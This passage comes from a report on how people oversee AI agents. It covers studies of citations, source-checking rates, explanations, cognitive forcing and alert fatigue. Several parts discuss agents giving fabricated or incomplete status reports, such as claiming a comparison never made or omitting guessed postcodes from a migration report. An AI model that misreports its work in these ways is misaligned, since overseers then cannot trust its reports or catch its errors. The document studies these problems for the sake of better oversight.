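Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came in the task directly after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. One success may have been enough to restore their trust in the agent. But the first figure comes from 12 people and the second from only six, and 9% is suspiciously low. Participants resolved about 39% when the silent defect came before the visible failure, so the six people should have returned to roughly that level if the effect of the failure had simply worn off. The difference between the two groups remained after adjustment for task difficulty, so it may be real, but its size is very uncertain.

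Learning about their own mistakes may have helped participants more. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28% (10 of 36) to 51% (18 of 35). They did extra checks about as often as before, and their confidence hardly changed, but they recognised the defect more often. Everyone got this feedback, so practice could explain the improvement equally well.

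### Claims, links and sources

A report can also give its reader something to check. Suppose the migration agent writes "The record counts match" and links to its source, the output of the command that counted them. The overseer still has to open the source and see whether it shows 1,200 records in both databases. A link may be missing, lead nowhere, or lead to a real document that doesn't support the claim.

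In ordinary chat, chatbots often seem to invoke an authority without linking to a source. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a chatbot said something checkable and the user replied. About 32% of the answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because in a small audit only two-thirds of the passages that the software had marked as invoking an authority did so, and the published records may have lost links that users could see.

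Chatbots that search the web now rarely link to invented pages. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 1% to 2% of their citations were hallucinated. But a working link doesn't mean that the source supports the claim. Singha Roy and colleagues found that it doesn't even mean the system has read the source.

Readers may treat the mere presence of a citation as evidence. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people asked a website their own questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had taken the citations at random from other people's questions. Those who checked the citations reported less trust. What they found may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts.

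### How often people open a source

Few people open sources when little is at stake. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google puts above some search results. The researchers counted only the first three sources in each summary. Someone who looks up a film's running time, for example, has little reason to check the answer.

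People who have a reason to check open more sources, but still only a minority of them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning references. The students clicked most often on ChatGPT's references, opening about 12% of them and hovering over about 22%, which can bring up a preview. If an overseer opened 12% of the sources in a report and recognised an unsupported claim 70% of the time, they would catch about 8% of such claims.

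People also seem to open sources more often when they are being observed. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 16 people who thought aloud on a video call clicked on sources in about 64% of cases. In the main experiment, participants worked alone online and clicked in 26% of cases. Of these 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one whenever they could.

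### Explanations compared with sources

In that main experiment, each person answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
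| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about −0.3 | about −0.2 | about 0.2 | about 0.1 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, which is what an overseer needs. The benefit was modest, though, because people with only the sources still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers. Where the values are negative, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right.

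When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but opened none. People who open sources may be more careful anyway, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, and an AI system's sources often won't be.

Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered yes when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make the share about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one. Readers could have found these contradictions without looking anything up, but most either didn't notice them or agreed with Theta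 anyway.

### An older test with the source on the screen

Sources help more when people read them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) showed some participants passages from Wikipedia. Eighty people, 16 for each kind of display, judged whether difficult claims were true. The AI was GPT-3.5, an older model that current ones outperform. The table gives the share of correct judgments, with claims grouped by whether the AI's explanation reached the right verdict, even for people who never saw that explanation.

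| Display | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| AI's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| AI's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help. Adding the passages to the explanation did not clearly help. Overall, people were about equally accurate with explanations (74%) and with passages (73%), but they needed 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and one minute with an explanation.

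That tie depends on how often the AI was wrong. GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. If a newer model were right 95% of the time and people treated its explanations in the same way, they would be correct on about 84% of claims with explanations and 78% with passages:

0.95 × 87% + 0.05 × 35% ≈ 84%

0.95 × 79% + 0.05 × 54% ≈ 78%

Explanations would then improve overall results and save time, but people would still accept about two-thirds of the model's remaining errors. This trade-off may suit someone who looks up facts all day, but it is a poor one for an overseer whose main job is to catch those errors. The more recent experiment by Irons and colleagues, on facts about threatened animals, suggests the same.

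### Links to the exact passage

Ten passages of nearly 190 words each are a lot to read to check one claim. *Traceable Text* (2024) describes a display that links individual phrases in an AI-generated summary to the matching passages in the source. In a usability study, the links helped readers answer questions about the two texts faster and more accurately, particularly when the summary contained hallucinations. But the questions required readers to inspect the source, and an overseer who notices nothing odd in a summary may never follow a link.

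Commercial products such as ChatGPT and NotebookLM also link statements to source files, but *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that these links don't show readers which parts of a summary are most likely to be wrong. An overseer reading a migration report with forty links wouldn't know which to open first, even if the only one they urgently needed was the link to guessed_postcodes.csv. A link can also reassure people who never open it, as some of the screenshots in Magentic-UI's cited answers did.

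### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An interface can require people to think before they see or accept the AI's answer. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, a term from medicine, where a doctor might have to rule out a second diagnosis before settling on the first.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions in a nutrition task. The 199 people in their analysis looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Ordinary displays showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In one of the three test versions, people chose first, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

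When the AI was wrong, people with the forcing versions picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people with the ordinary displays. They followed the AI's mistake 48% of the time instead of 64%. People without AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, forcing made almost no difference (57% against 56%).

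These figures combine the three versions, which did not differ significantly, so they can't show that committing to a choice works better than a simple delay.

People rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted these versions a little less and were less keen to use them, but neither difference was statistically significant. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction could easily pick one that hides more errors.

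Forcing also doesn't work in every setting. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations.

### A newer test with AI-written plans

Language models often produce a plan and a long draft, which a person can't easily write first. So *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions asked after the AI had done its work. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans and repeated it in the drafts.

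Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then chose a step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed in including it. A second group picked the most important step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered neither. Everyone then rated the work again.

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task feel more demanding, but participants thought the what-if question was more helpful. Asking both questions did not add to the benefit and may have reduced it. The errors differed from task to task, so the experiment can't show which kinds of error each question helps expose.

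Since participants saw the AI's work before they gave any opinion, this doesn't test the effect of deciding first. An overseer could still use that idea without doing the agent's job. Before opening the migration report, they could write down two things that might go wrong and what the report should include about each. If they wrote "blank postcodes", they would notice that "1,200 records migrated" doesn't mention them. As with the tests in *Looks Fine to Me*, this depends on thinking of the right risk.

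### Checking the report against the record

All of these aids work only if the report describes what the agent did. If the migration agent writes "I compared the customer numbers in both databases" but never made the comparison, clear wording makes the false claim easier to believe. A checklist would mark the comparison as done, and an overseer who had decided in advance to look for lost customers would be falsely reassured. The report is meant to save the overseer from checking other sources, but they could discover the problem only by doing so.

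Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5 includes an instruction for the model to "audit each claim against a tool result from this session" before it reports progress. A tool result is what a command or program returned when the model ran it, so the model can check its claims against something other than its own account. The model should report only work it can support with evidence, say if it hasn't verified something or has skipped a step, and include the output of any failed test. It should state finished, verified work without hedging.

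Anthropic reports that this nearly eliminated fabricated status reports in its tests, even on tasks designed to provoke them. The guide doesn't give the number of tasks or the rate of fabrication before and after. "Nearly eliminated" could mean a fall from 30% to 1% or from 3% to 0.1%, and the difference would matter to someone who reads ten reports a day.

The instruction also covers only the claims the model makes. "1,200 records migrated" would pass the audit because a tool result supports it, and every sentence of the 6,000-word account would pass too. To bring the guessed postcodes into the report, the agent would have to go through its tool results, including the 14 rejected rows, for anything the user would want to know and check that the report mentions it.

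A model that checks its own report may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. Anthropic says that separate verifier agents, which start without the first agent's context, tend to do better than self-criticism. Without that context, they would also be less likely to accept "pass B" as a sufficient explanation.

### The cost of too many warnings

The interface can warn the overseer when a checker finds something doubtful. But each warning takes time, and people learn to ignore real warnings after repeated false alarms, which clinicians call alert fatigue. Similarly, in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people refused fewer dangerous commands after a long run of mostly harmless ones.

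The problem is worse when faults are rare. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports, 20 of them faulty, and a checker can be set to flag either anything slightly doubtful or only what looks clearly wrong. Suppose also that both settings are equally good at telling faulty reports from sound ones, with a d′ of about 2.6, and differ only in how readily they flag a report.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
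|---|---|---|
| Faulty reports flagged | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Sound reports flagged | 98 of 980 (10%) | 10 of 980 (1%) |
| Total warnings | 116 | 22 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 16% | 55% |

The sensitive setting is better if the overseer investigates every warning properly. At ten minutes each, that would take over 19 hours, compared with less than four for the strict setting. If the overseer gets tired and investigates only half of the 116 warnings, they will find about nine faulty reports. With the strict setting, they could investigate all 22 and find 12.
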